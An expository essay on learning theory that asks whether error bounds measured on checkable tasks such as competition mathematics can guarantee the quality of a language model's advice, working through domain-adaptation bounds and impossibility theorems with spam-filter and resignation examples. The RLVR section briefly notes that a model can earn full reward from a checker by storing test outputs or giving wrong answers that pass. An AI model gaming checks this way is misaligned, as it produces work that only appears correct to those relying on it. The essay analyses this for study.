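# Can performance guarantees carry across domains in language model training?

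## What it would mean for a guarantee to carry from checkable tasks to advice

Developers first train a language model on very large collections of text, then train it further to improve its replies. A growing part of this later training uses verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or computer code that must pass tests. People then ask the same model about quarrels, illnesses and careers, where no program can check the answers. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of when performance on some data carries over to other data, have worked on this kind of gap between training and use for about two decades. The question here is whether their theorems allow someone who has measured a model on checkable tasks to put a limit on how bad its advice can be.

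Suppose a model gets 95% of competition mathematics problems right. A user tells it about a tiring job, some savings and a job offer that might not come through, and asks whether to resign. What can the user conclude from the 95% about the model's advice?

### Domains and error

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a pair: a probability distribution over inputs, and a labelling function that gives the right label for each input. This is more exact than the everyday sense of a domain as a subject, like law or chemistry. For a language model, the inputs are questions, and the labelling function is better called a scoring rule, because what matters is how good an answer is. The competition problems and their answer key form the source domain, where someone has measured performance. Requests for career advice, together with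 whatever determines how good the advice is, form the target domain, where someone wants the model to perform well. Such advice is open-ended, meaning that it has no reference answer and its quality depends on judgement or later consequences.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and need not be whole numbers. Ben-David and colleagues allow fractional labels for cases where the labelling is partly random, and the same device suits advice: if six users in ten would call a reply good, its score is 0.6. Error is then one minus the expected score,

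$$\text{err}(\pi) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a question from the distribution $D$, $y$ is a reply that the model $\pi$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ is the score.

An examiner never observes this expected error, only the sample error, which is the average over a finite list of questions. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) calls these two quantities true risk and empirical risk. People who test language models have recently adopted a similar distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to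 *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### A guarantee inside one domain

Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 competition problems at random, after training has finished, and the model gets 950 right. The sample error is 0.05. The draws are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, applies. With $m$ questions, the chance that the expected error exceeds the sample error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Call the acceptable chance of failure $\delta$, solve for $t$, and the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

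$$\text{err} \le \text{sample error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 1,000 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.039, so the examiner can put the model's accuracy on such problems at 91.1% or higher. If the model had answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly, that lower bound would be 82.8%. Halving the square root requires four times as many questions.

This is a guarantee in the sense used below, a statement that error is at most a given number, with a given probability, under stated assumptions. The formula does not depend on the model's size or training method, because the examiner fixed the model before drawing the questions. If a developer instead tries 1,000 versions of the model on the same 1,000 problems and keeps the best, the formula has to cover every version at once, and the allowance grows from 3.9 to 7.0 points. The same difficulty is worse when a model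 is tested on the problems it trained on, since training is a search through an enormous number of possible models.

Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee has two limits. It covers average error over questions, so a model with 5% error may still fail on nearly every problem of some rare type. It also applies only to the distribution of questions and the scoring rule used in the derivation, so a bound derived for competition problems still holds for those problems but doesn't limit errors in advice about whether to resign from a job.

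### Two ways of rewarding an answer

Most training on checkable tasks now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the method under that name. The model generates replies to a training question, a program checks them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that pass. Formally, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[v(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $v$ is a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the KL term, with weight $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from its state before this stage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two simple examples. For the sum of all primes below 20, the checker extracts the final number from the reply and compares it with 77. For a function that computes Fibonacci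 numbers, the checker runs it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stored those three results would also pass. More generally, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains, training with rewards of 0 and 1 maximises the probability that the checker accepts a reply, so a wrong answer that passes earns as much as a right one.

Where no program can check the reply, developers usually train a second model to score it. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method. Hired labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same request. The researchers then fitted a reward model $r_\phi$, which assigns a number to a request and a reply, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the reply the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.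 The difference between two scores estimates the log odds that a labeller prefers one reply to the other. The researchers then trained the language model to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)]$ minus a KL penalty, which is the RLVR objective with a learned score in place of the checker. They also tried adding a term to maintain performance on ordinary text. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they could misjudge what a user wanted because they had not written the requests themselves.

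### What changes between the competition and the resignation

The most obvious change from checkable tasks to advice is in the questions. A competition problem contains everything a solver needs, whereas the user's message probably leaves out the rent, the notice period and what happened the last time they resigned. If only the questions changed, the case would resemble the standard example in the theory, a spam filter that learns from one person's mail and then sorts another's. Both people want the same thing from the filter.

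The form of the answer also changes. On a competition problem, the checker looks only at the final result and ignores the reasoning before it, so any two replies either match or do not. With advice, the whole text may count, including the order of the points and any question the model should have asked before answering. Advice can also be partly right, for example about the user's savings but not about the offer they are considering.

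The scoring rule is the hardest change to deal with because the candidate rules conflict. A program could check that the reply makes a recommendation and stays under 300 words, which is perfectly verifiable but has almost nothing to do with whether the advice is good. The user could rate the reply that evening, or the reply could be scored a year later by how things turned out. A warm reply that endorses the resignation the user already had in mind may well score higher that evening, and a dull one that says to get the offer in writing first may well score higher after a year. Outcomes are also hard to turn into a score because the user either left or stayed, and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's researchers met a version of this problem when they asked labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation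 about how people would eventually use the text.

Each of these scoring rules defines a different target domain, even when the requests are the same. So we can't say definitely whether the guarantee carries over to advice until someone specifies the rule.

These things can be varied one at a time. In some of the training runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the competition problems stay and a reward model replaces the checker. The resignation question, though, changes them all at once, which puts it outside the main body of the theory. Redko and colleagues sort transfer problems by whether the inputs change, the task changes, or both do, and they devote their survey to the case where only the inputs change, which they consider the most common. Ben-David and colleagues allow the labelling function to differ between domains, but they expect the difference to be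 small in practice. That is reasonable for spam, but it would need an argument when the labels come from an answer key in one domain and from how a year of someone's life turns out in the other.

### Improving, predicting and bounding

The claim that mathematical training "generalises" to advice can mean any of three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

People who say a guarantee carries may mean that training on the source improves performance on the target. Yin and colleagues found such an improvement when they trained a small model on competition problems with a checker. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares conversational replies, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. That gain is large, but it comes from one training run and one test, and it doesn't guarantee a minimum gain in the next run. Lambert, who is enthusiastic about the method, writes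 only that gains extend to "(some) domains" the model has never seen. *Tulu 3* reports better test scores on each task the model was trained for, but cautions that a higher average across all evaluations "is not guaranteed".

Or they may mean that source scores predict target scores, so that across many models, the ones that do better at mathematics also tend to give better advice. This pattern would help someone choose between models, but it would depend on which models people had built so far, and a new way of training could break it. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, two models less than a point apart on a mathematics test were 31 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, propose a different kind of prediction. They accept that it is by definition difficult to know whether reward models generalise to domains where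 people cannot measure quality, so they propose forecasting it from looser analogies, such as the step from simple mathematics to university-level problems. Success on the analogy makes success on the real case more likely, but the method does not establish how much more likely.

The remaining possibility is that source error bounds target error. This means that for every model that meets certain assumptions, the target error is at most some number that one can calculate from the source error and other known quantities. The best-known bounds add a measure of the distance between the two domains to the source error. Only this possibility is a guarantee, and it is a far stronger claim than the others because it has to hold for the worst model the assumptions allow. Two models could give identical replies to every competition problem, yet one might advise carefully while the other tells everyone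 to resign today. Competition problems alone can't distinguish them, so a useful bound also needs either an assumption that ties the two domains together or target grades, which are trusted scores for replies to questions from the target domain. If the calculated limit is 1 or more, the bound may be correct, but it is vacuous because it permits every possible error.

Improvement and error bounds can each occur without the other. Training on mathematics might raise a model's advice from terrible to poor without giving any bound on its error. An examiner who has grades for the advice might be able to guarantee an error below 0.3, even if the training had not improved the advice at all.

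### From labels to generated text

Much of the theory concerns classifiers that output 0 or 1, while a language model writes paragraphs and gives a different reply each time. This is a small obstacle within a single domain, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores be independent and bounded. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the randomness of generation as an extra input, so that once the noise is fixed, the question and the model determine the reply. They add separate margins of error for the draw of the questions and the draw of the replies, which makes the bound somewhat loose. For a fixed model with 1,000 new questions and one reply to each, their formula gives a margin of 8.6 points at the 95% level, compared with the 3.9 points calculated above by treating each question and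 its reply as a single draw. With 64 replies per question, their margin falls to 4.8 points. They also assume that a grader can score replies in the new domain, which is true of a mathematics checker given new problems, but the resignation example has no such grader.

Bounding the error takes more care with a reward model than with a checker, whose scores are already bounded. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the fitting loss unchanged. They also have no natural unit. Yin and colleagues divided theirs by 20 to bring them nearer the checker's scale when they mixed the two. Turning such scores into an error between 0 and 1 means choosing a cap and a scale, and the error depends on that choice. The allowance also grows in proportion to the range of the reward, so a reward with the values −1, 0 and 1 needs twice the allowance of a pass-or-fail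 one. This is awkward for life outcomes, because a scale with financial ruin at one end leaves only a few hundredths between an adequate year and a good one, which is less than an allowance of 3.9 points.

The extension is even looser across domains. Proofs for classifiers rely on the fact that two models that mostly match the right labels must mostly match each other, and we can see where two classifiers disagree without knowing the right labels. But two pieces of advice can differ in every sentence and deserve the same score. The natural fix is to measure disagreement by the difference between the two replies' scores, but that requires the scoring rule for advice, so unlabelled questions alone are no longer enough.

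## Bounds built from source error and the distance between domains

Two models can agree on every competition problem and still give opposite advice about resigning. Ben-David and colleagues measured how much the rate of disagreement between two models can change from one domain to another, and added that amount to the source error to get a bound on the target error. Their theorems cover models that answer every question with 0 or 1, such as a spam filter or an adviser that can only reply "stay" (0) or "resign" (1). That adviser is enough to show what happens to the bound for advice.

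A model $h$ has error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target domain. The functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the right answer to each question in the source and target, respectively. The quantity $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ is the proportion of source questions that two models, $h$ and $h'$, answer differently.

### Why the distance should depend on the models

The simplest bound in the paper, Theorem 1, is

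$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S,D_T) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the variation divergence, $2\sup_B|\Pr_S[B]-\Pr_T[B]|$, where $B$ can be any set of questions. It equals twice the largest difference between a set's frequency in one domain and its frequency in the other. The last term is the average difference between the two scoring rules, taken over whichever domain makes it smaller.

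The proof measures the model's error on source questions twice, once under each rule. The two errors differ by at most the average difference between the rules. The remaining gap is between the model's error on source questions and its error on target questions under the same rule. Only the change of questions can cause this gap, so the variation divergence bounds it.

For competition problems and career advice, the set of all competition problems has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The variation divergence is therefore 2, although the target error it helps bound cannot exceed 1. A more careful proof would halve the term, but the bound would still be at least 1 and therefore vacuous. The divergence can also be 2 for far more similar domains, such as two people's mailboxes, if all of one person's mail carries that person's address and all of the other's carries a different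 one. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate this divergence accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

They therefore measured only the differences that could affect the models in question. A filter that never looks at the address cannot go wrong because of it. Let the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that training might produce. The $\mathcal H$-divergence is

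$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\big|,$$

which is the variation divergence restricted to sets of questions that some model in the class can pick out.

Estimating the divergence doesn't require correct answers to the questions. The estimate comes from training a model from the class to distinguish equal numbers of source questions, labeled 0, and target questions, labeled 1. If the best model in the class misclassifies a fraction $e$ of them, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, provided that reversing all of a model's answers gives another model in the class. A best error of 50% gives a divergence of 0, an error of 30% gives 0.8, and perfect separation gives 2.

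To bound error, however, one has to know where two models part ways, so Ben-David and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs. For each pair $h,h'$ they defined a new classifier that outputs 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. The set of all these patterns of disagreement is $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, and its divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

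Estimating this distance again requires a classifier that tells the domains apart, but this classifier uses the disagreement between two models. Whenever the two models disagree on a question, it guesses that the question came from the target. The search is for two models that agree on as many source questions as possible and disagree on as many target questions as possible, or the reverse.

Each pair the search finds gives only a lower bound on the divergence, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that the exact search is usually intractable for neural networks and that approximations underestimate the divergence.

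### The main bound and its proof

Theorem 2 holds for every model $h$ in the class at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m'$ unlabelled questions from each domain,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m')+\ln(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The hat marks an estimate from the samples. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of the class. It is the largest number of questions for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The joint error $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the model in the class that makes this sum smallest.

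The proof needs only the triangle inequality for disagreement. If two sets of answers differ on a question, at least one of them must differ from any third set. So whenever $h$ is wrong on a target question, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

Nobody has target grades, so the next step moves the disagreement to the source. By the definition of the divergence, the rate at which any two models in the class disagree changes by at most half the divergence between domains:

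$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}.$$

On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*).$$

Putting these together and collecting the two errors of $h^*$ into $\lambda$ gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda.$$

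The square root in the theorem allows for error in estimating the divergence from samples. An examiner who measures the source error on a finite test would also add the Hoeffding allowance. The theorem holds even if the two domains have different scoring rules, but if the rules conflict, no single model can do well under both, so $\lambda$ is large.

### A case where the bound is useful

Suppose a family of spam filters gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 100, based on its wording, and calls it spam if the score is above a cut-off. The filters differ only in the cut-off, so the family's VC dimension is 1. The existing users' messages have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and these users regard everything above 60 as spam. A new user's messages have scores spread evenly from 5 to 100, and this user regards everything above 62 as spam. A filter with a cut-off of 57 misclassifies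 3% of the existing users' messages.

Two filters disagree about exactly those messages whose scores lie between their cut-offs. The range whose frequency differs most is 0 to 5, which holds 5% of the existing users' mail and none of the new user's, so half the divergence is 0.05. A filter with its cut-off at 62 would make no errors for the new user and 2% for the others. No cut-off has a smaller total, so $\lambda$ is 0.02. Leaving sampling aside, the bound is

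$$0.03+0.05+0.02=0.10.$$

The filter's true error for the new user is 5.3%, so a guarantee of at most 10% error is correct and useful, even though the two mailboxes share no messages and their variation divergence is 2.

Sampling loosens the guarantee further. At the 95% confidence level, the square-root term is 0.023 with a million unlabelled messages from each domain, but 0.55 with a thousand. Calculating $\lambda$ also required knowing both cut-offs. Someone applying the theorem to a real new user would have to assume a value for it.

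### The same calculation for advice

Now suppose the source is competition problems posed as yes-or-no questions, and the target is requests for advice on whether to resign. Suppose also that the class contains two models, one careful and one reckless in the advice it gives, that give the same answer to every competition problem and opposite answers to every request for advice. Their disagreement rate is 0 on the source and 1 on the target, so half the divergence is 1. The bound is therefore at least 1 for every model in the class, including one that answers every competition problem correctly.

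Such a pair is easy to construct by adding a rule to the careful adviser that reverses its answer whenever the message is not a mathematics problem. The rule only has to distinguish mathematics problems from requests for advice. If it misclassifies 1% of each, the original and altered models disagree on 1% of the problems and 99% of the requests, and half the divergence is still 0.98. The bound therefore becomes looser as the models in the class get better at distinguishing the two kinds of message.

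It is fair to object that nobody would train the reckless adviser, and a smaller class could exclude it by containing only models that a particular training procedure could plausibly produce. The theorem holds for that class too, and the divergence might be well below 1. But someone would then have to show that no two models in the smaller class differ much more over advice than over mathematics. Training twenty models and comparing them would not show this, because it would reveal only the largest difference among those twenty.

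There is also some reason to doubt that the difference would be small. Two models in Yin and colleagues' experiments had similar mathematics scores but were 31 points apart in conversation. If they also agreed on mathematics problem by problem, which can't be inferred from their similar scores alone, half the divergence would be roughly 0.3 or more.

### What λ means for advice

The joint error $\lambda$ could well be small, since a single model could be good at both mathematics and advice, as some people are. If one model had an error of 0.02 on the problems and 0.10 on the requests, $\lambda$ would be at most 0.12.

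$\lambda$ is hard to estimate because half of its definition is an error on the target, which takes target grades to measure. Ben-David and colleagues write that with enough target data to estimate that error accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave an earlier version of the theory in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They point out that in ordinary learning on a single domain, a large training sample reveals when a class contains no good model, because every model in the class does badly on it. Across domains, the source sample can fail to reveal this, since the rule to be learned may match some model in the class perfectly on the source and be far from all of them on the target. They believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems, because the rule for the target is usually about as simple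 as the rule for the source. This is easier to accept for part-of-speech tagging, their example, than for the step from mathematics to advice.

The choice of scoring rule also sets a minimum for $\lambda$. Suppose replies are scored by the share of people they please, and people disagree so much about advice that even the best possible reply would please only 70% of them on average. Every model then has a target error of at least 0.3, so $\lambda$ and the bound are also at least 0.3.

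Making the class larger cannot raise $\lambda$ and may lower it, because the class becomes more likely to contain a model that does well on both domains. But a larger class can also raise the divergence, and never lowers it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. If the class contains only two models, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1, the $\mathcal H$-divergence between any two domains is 0. If it contains every possible model, the divergence becomes the variation divergence again. Language models are close to this second extreme, where a small $\lambda$ is plausible and the divergence is near its maximum.

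### Later refinements

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, removed the restriction to answers of 0 or 1. For a loss function $L$ that measures how far apart two answers are, they defined the discrepancy

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_S}L(h,h')-\mathbb{E}_{D_T}L(h,h')\big|.$$

When $L$ only indicates whether two answers differ, this equals half the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. For written advice, $L$ would be the difference between two replies' scores, so even estimating the divergence would require grades for replies in the target domain.

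Mansour and colleagues also took $\lambda$ apart. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best models in the class for the source and for the target. Their Theorem 8 is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)+\varepsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

This can be much tighter. If the class contains a single model with error 0.2 on each of two identical domains, Theorem 8 gives 0.2, whereas the bound with $\lambda$ includes that error three times and gives 0.6. The two bounds are equal in the spam example, at 0.10, and in general either can be smaller. The refinement removes some double counting, but the best achievable target error and the distance between the best target model and the best source model remain unknown, because both depend on target grades.

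Mansour and colleagues found a limit to how far reweighting the source sample can reduce the discrepancy between domains. If the class can pick out a region that contains a share $p$ of the target sample and none of the source sample, no reweighting of the source brings the discrepancy below $p$. Requests for advice form such a region with $p$ equal to 1, so a developer would not bring the discrepancy below 1 by giving more weight to the competition problems that most resemble advice, such as word problems about savings.

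Zhao and colleagues replaced $\lambda$ with the difference between the two scoring rules. Their bound has the same form as Theorem 1, but uses a divergence based on the class instead of the variation divergence. The scoring-rule term does not depend on which models are in the class, and it is zero under covariate shift, the assumption that the questions change but the scoring rule does not. In one of their examples, this term is 1/2 while $\lambda$ is 1.

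They state the bound for any class of models, but the class must contain the two scoring rules or come close to them, a condition that Wang and Mao (2024) supply in an appendix to *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*. Without this condition the bound can fail. Suppose the only filter in the class lets everything through, the existing users receive no spam, and the new user receives only spam. The source error, the divergence and the difference between the rules are then all 0, but the target error is 1.

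For advice, the new term has an advantage over $\lambda$, because the two rules need only agree on average over one of the domains. If the people who judge advice also marked competition answers, they would presumably agree with the answer key nearly every time, so the term would be close to 0 without a single grade for advice. But half the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence would still be 1, because agreement about competition answers does not rule out the reckless adviser.

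Wang and Mao's own bounds measure distance with f-divergences, a family of measures that average some function of the ratio between a question's probabilities in the two domains. The best-known member is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers of 0 or 1, their KL version is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{2K}+\lambda,\qquad K=\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H,\ t}\Big\{t\,\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\ln\!\big(1-\varepsilon_S(h,h')+\varepsilon_S(h,h')\,e^{t}\big)\Big\}.$$

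The model $h$ is now fixed as the one someone intends to use, and the search covers only the other model, $h'$. Methods for estimating target accuracy from unlabelled questions also use this idea. In the spam example, the ordinary KL divergence between the mailboxes is infinite because the addresses never coincide, but $K$ is about 0.0015, and the square-root term adds 0.055 to the bound, close to the 0.05 found earlier. For the careful adviser, taking the reckless one as $h'$ reduces the expression in braces to $t$, which grows without limit, so the bound is infinite.

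An earlier bound based on f-divergences contained an absolute value that the corresponding training algorithm left out. Wang and Mao prove a bound without the absolute value, which brings the theory in line with practice. When they put the absolute value back into training, the estimated divergence exploded. They keep $\lambda$ in their main results and acknowledge that nobody can compute it without target labels.

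Leaving out every model whose source error is above some limit $r$ also tightens the bound. This cannot exclude the reckless adviser without also excluding the careful one, because the two are equally good at competition problems. If $r$ is too low, it may also exclude the model that does best on both domains together, which raises $\lambda$. According to *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023), such localised distances could not be estimated in standard domain adaptation, where the target has no labels.

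Breitholtz and Johansson compared 25 published bounds, including most of those above. They found that 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and that none of the 25 papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. They regard the other three bounds as usable under two assumptions: covariate shift, and overlap, which means that every question possible in the target is also possible in the source. Moving from competition mathematics to advice violates both assumptions, because a request about resigning never appears in a mathematics competition and no answer key covers it.

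### Using a loose bound as a guide

Defenders of the theory can reply that a bound far too loose to serve as a guarantee may still identify what matters. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by classifying Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as positive (four or five stars) or negative (one or two). They trained simple linear classifiers on counts of each review's words and word pairs, with clothing as the target domain. For each kind of product they had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones.

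Theorem 2 gives no useful guarantee here. With the VC dimension of 1,601 that they give for these classifiers, the square-root term alone is about 9, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million unlabelled reviews from each domain. They say they had much too little data for meaningful numbers. They dropped the term, treated $\lambda$ as negligible because words of praise and complaint are much the same for all products, and estimated the distance by training a linear classifier to tell reviews from two domains apart, which can only underestimate it. The approximation was still useful for comparing options. Sources that were further away by this measure produced higher error on clothing. They also used the distance to decide how much weight to give a small number of labelled clothing reviews, and the weights that minimised the approximate bound gave low error in practice.

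The 2006 paper has a similar result for part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Ben-David and colleagues trained taggers on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of representing the words. One of these, structural correspondence learning, matches words from the two domains that appear in similar contexts.

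| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The best representation has both a low source loss and a low divergence, as the theory predicts. With the original features, the divergence is 1.796, which means that a classifier could tell newspaper text from biomedical text about 95% of the time. The bound is vacuous at that divergence, yet the tagger still labeled three quarters of the biomedical words correctly, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a model will do badly.

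The theory has been most useful for designing training methods. If the target error is at most the source error plus a divergence and a small term, it makes sense to train a network to reduce the source error and the divergence together. Wang and Mao did this with their divergence on 15,500 images in four styles, from clip art to photographs. Their method averaged 70.2% accuracy on the new style, compared with 46.1% for a standard network without adaptation and 68.5% for the earlier f-divergence method.

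But a method that reduces only the measurable terms in the bound may increase $\lambda$, which it can't measure. Zhao and colleagues give an example with numbers on a line. The source questions lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. The target questions lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 1 only between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both, so $\lambda$ is 0. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the range from 0 to 1. The divergence falls to 0, but the right answers are now opposite in the two domains. Any model that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target question, and $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

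Something similar could happen with mathematics and advice. A model should answer a competition problem, but the right response to an incomplete request for advice may be to ask for the missing facts. Training that made the two kinds of message indistinguishable inside the network would reduce the divergence, but it would also destroy the information the model needs to choose between answering and asking.

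Zhao and colleagues also found this kind of harm in real training. They trained networks to recognise handwritten or photographed digits from one collection while also training them to represent a second collection similarly. In four such pairings, accuracy on the second collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined. Training accuracy on the first collection kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from it.

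## What cannot be guaranteed without graded answers from the target

Most of the bounds so far contain a term that nobody can measure without target grades. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no procedure can avoid this problem in general if it sees only graded source questions and ungraded target questions. The bounds cover even the simplest procedure, which learns from the source and uses the result on the target, but the theorem also applies to procedures that study the target questions.

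### Two worlds with the same data

The adviser that can only reply "stay" or "resign" could be trained in either of two imagined worlds, which contain the same competition problems, answer key and requests for advice. The right answer to every request is "stay" in the stay world and "resign" in the resign world. A developer trains the adviser on graded competition problems and as many ungraded requests as the training program can use. This data is the same in both worlds, so training produces the same adviser in both. If training involves chance, each possible adviser is as likely in one world as in the other.

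Every reply the adviser gives is right in one world and wrong in the other, so

$$\text{err}_{\text{stay}} + \text{err}_{\text{resign}} = 1.$$

An adviser that says "stay" to 70% of users has an error of 0.3 in the stay world and 0.7 in the resign world. Whatever the split, the error is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, so no adviser can guarantee a lower error than a coin toss. Neither more competition problems nor more ungraded requests would help, because both are the same in the two worlds. A single request with a trusted grade would show which world is the real one.

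The errors sum to 1 for any two worlds that grade every request oppositely, even if the right answer varies from request to request. Two worlds that disagree on only some requests give a weaker bound. If they agree on 70% of requests, such as those from people with no savings and no other offer, and disagree on the rest, the errors sum to at least 0.3. The error is then at least 0.15 in one of the worlds, so nobody without target grades can guarantee an error below that.

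This is a worst-case argument, and it gives no reason to think that the bad world is likely. But a single far-fetched world is enough to break a guarantee if the assumptions allow it. Someone who believes that skill at mathematics carries over to advice can accept this argument, but they need a reason to think one world is more likely than the other. Mathematics scores can't provide that reason because they would be the same in both worlds.

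### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked which kinds of similarity between domains would rule out pairs of worlds like the one in this example. They considered three assumptions: a small $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence, a small $\lambda$, and covariate shift, which here requires only that any question possible in both domains has the same right answer in both. The main bound in the previous section implies that a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either.

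In both theorems, a learner $\mathcal A$ receives a sample $L$ of $m$ graded source questions and a sample $U$ of $n$ ungraded target questions. Theorem 1 concerns classes that behave, on some set of questions, like filters with different cut-offs: the sets of questions that the models label 1 are nested inside one another, and there are more than two such sets. For every $\eta>0$ there are a source domain and a distribution of target questions such that, for every learner and all $m$ and $n$, some labelling function satisfies $\lambda\le\eta$ and covariate shift, and yet

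$$\Pr_{L,U}\big[\varepsilon_T(\mathcal A(L,U)) \ge \tfrac12\big] \ge \tfrac12.$$

Theorem 2 has the same conclusion with $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\le\eta$ in place of $\lambda\le\eta$. It covers any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible questions.

The spam filters from the previous section, which see only a message's suspicion score and block everything above a cut-off, illustrate both constructions. For Theorem 1, suppose that 97% of the existing users' messages have low scores and are legitimate, 2% have higher scores and are spam, and 1% have the highest scores and are legitimate, perhaps bank alerts that look like scams. A new user receives only messages in this highest range, with scores that fall between those of the bank alerts but never match them. If the new user's messages are all legitimate, a filter that lets everything through has an error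 of 2% on the source and 0 on the target. If they are all spam, a filter that blocks everything above the low scores has errors of 1% and 0. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.02 in either case, and it can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking the 2% and the 1%. Covariate shift holds because no score occurs in both mailboxes. A learner cannot tell from the data which case is true, and its filter's target errors in the two cases again sum to 1. The problem is the divergence, half of which is 0.99.

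For Theorem 2, suppose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The existing users' messages are spread evenly over the odd scores and are all legitimate. The new user's messages are spread evenly over the even scores. Any range of scores holds almost the same share of both sets of messages, so half the divergence is only 0.002. But the new user's messages could all be legitimate or all be spam, and the data fit both possibilities equally well. If they are all spam, $\lambda$ is 0.998, because no cut-off can separate even scores from the odd ones between them.

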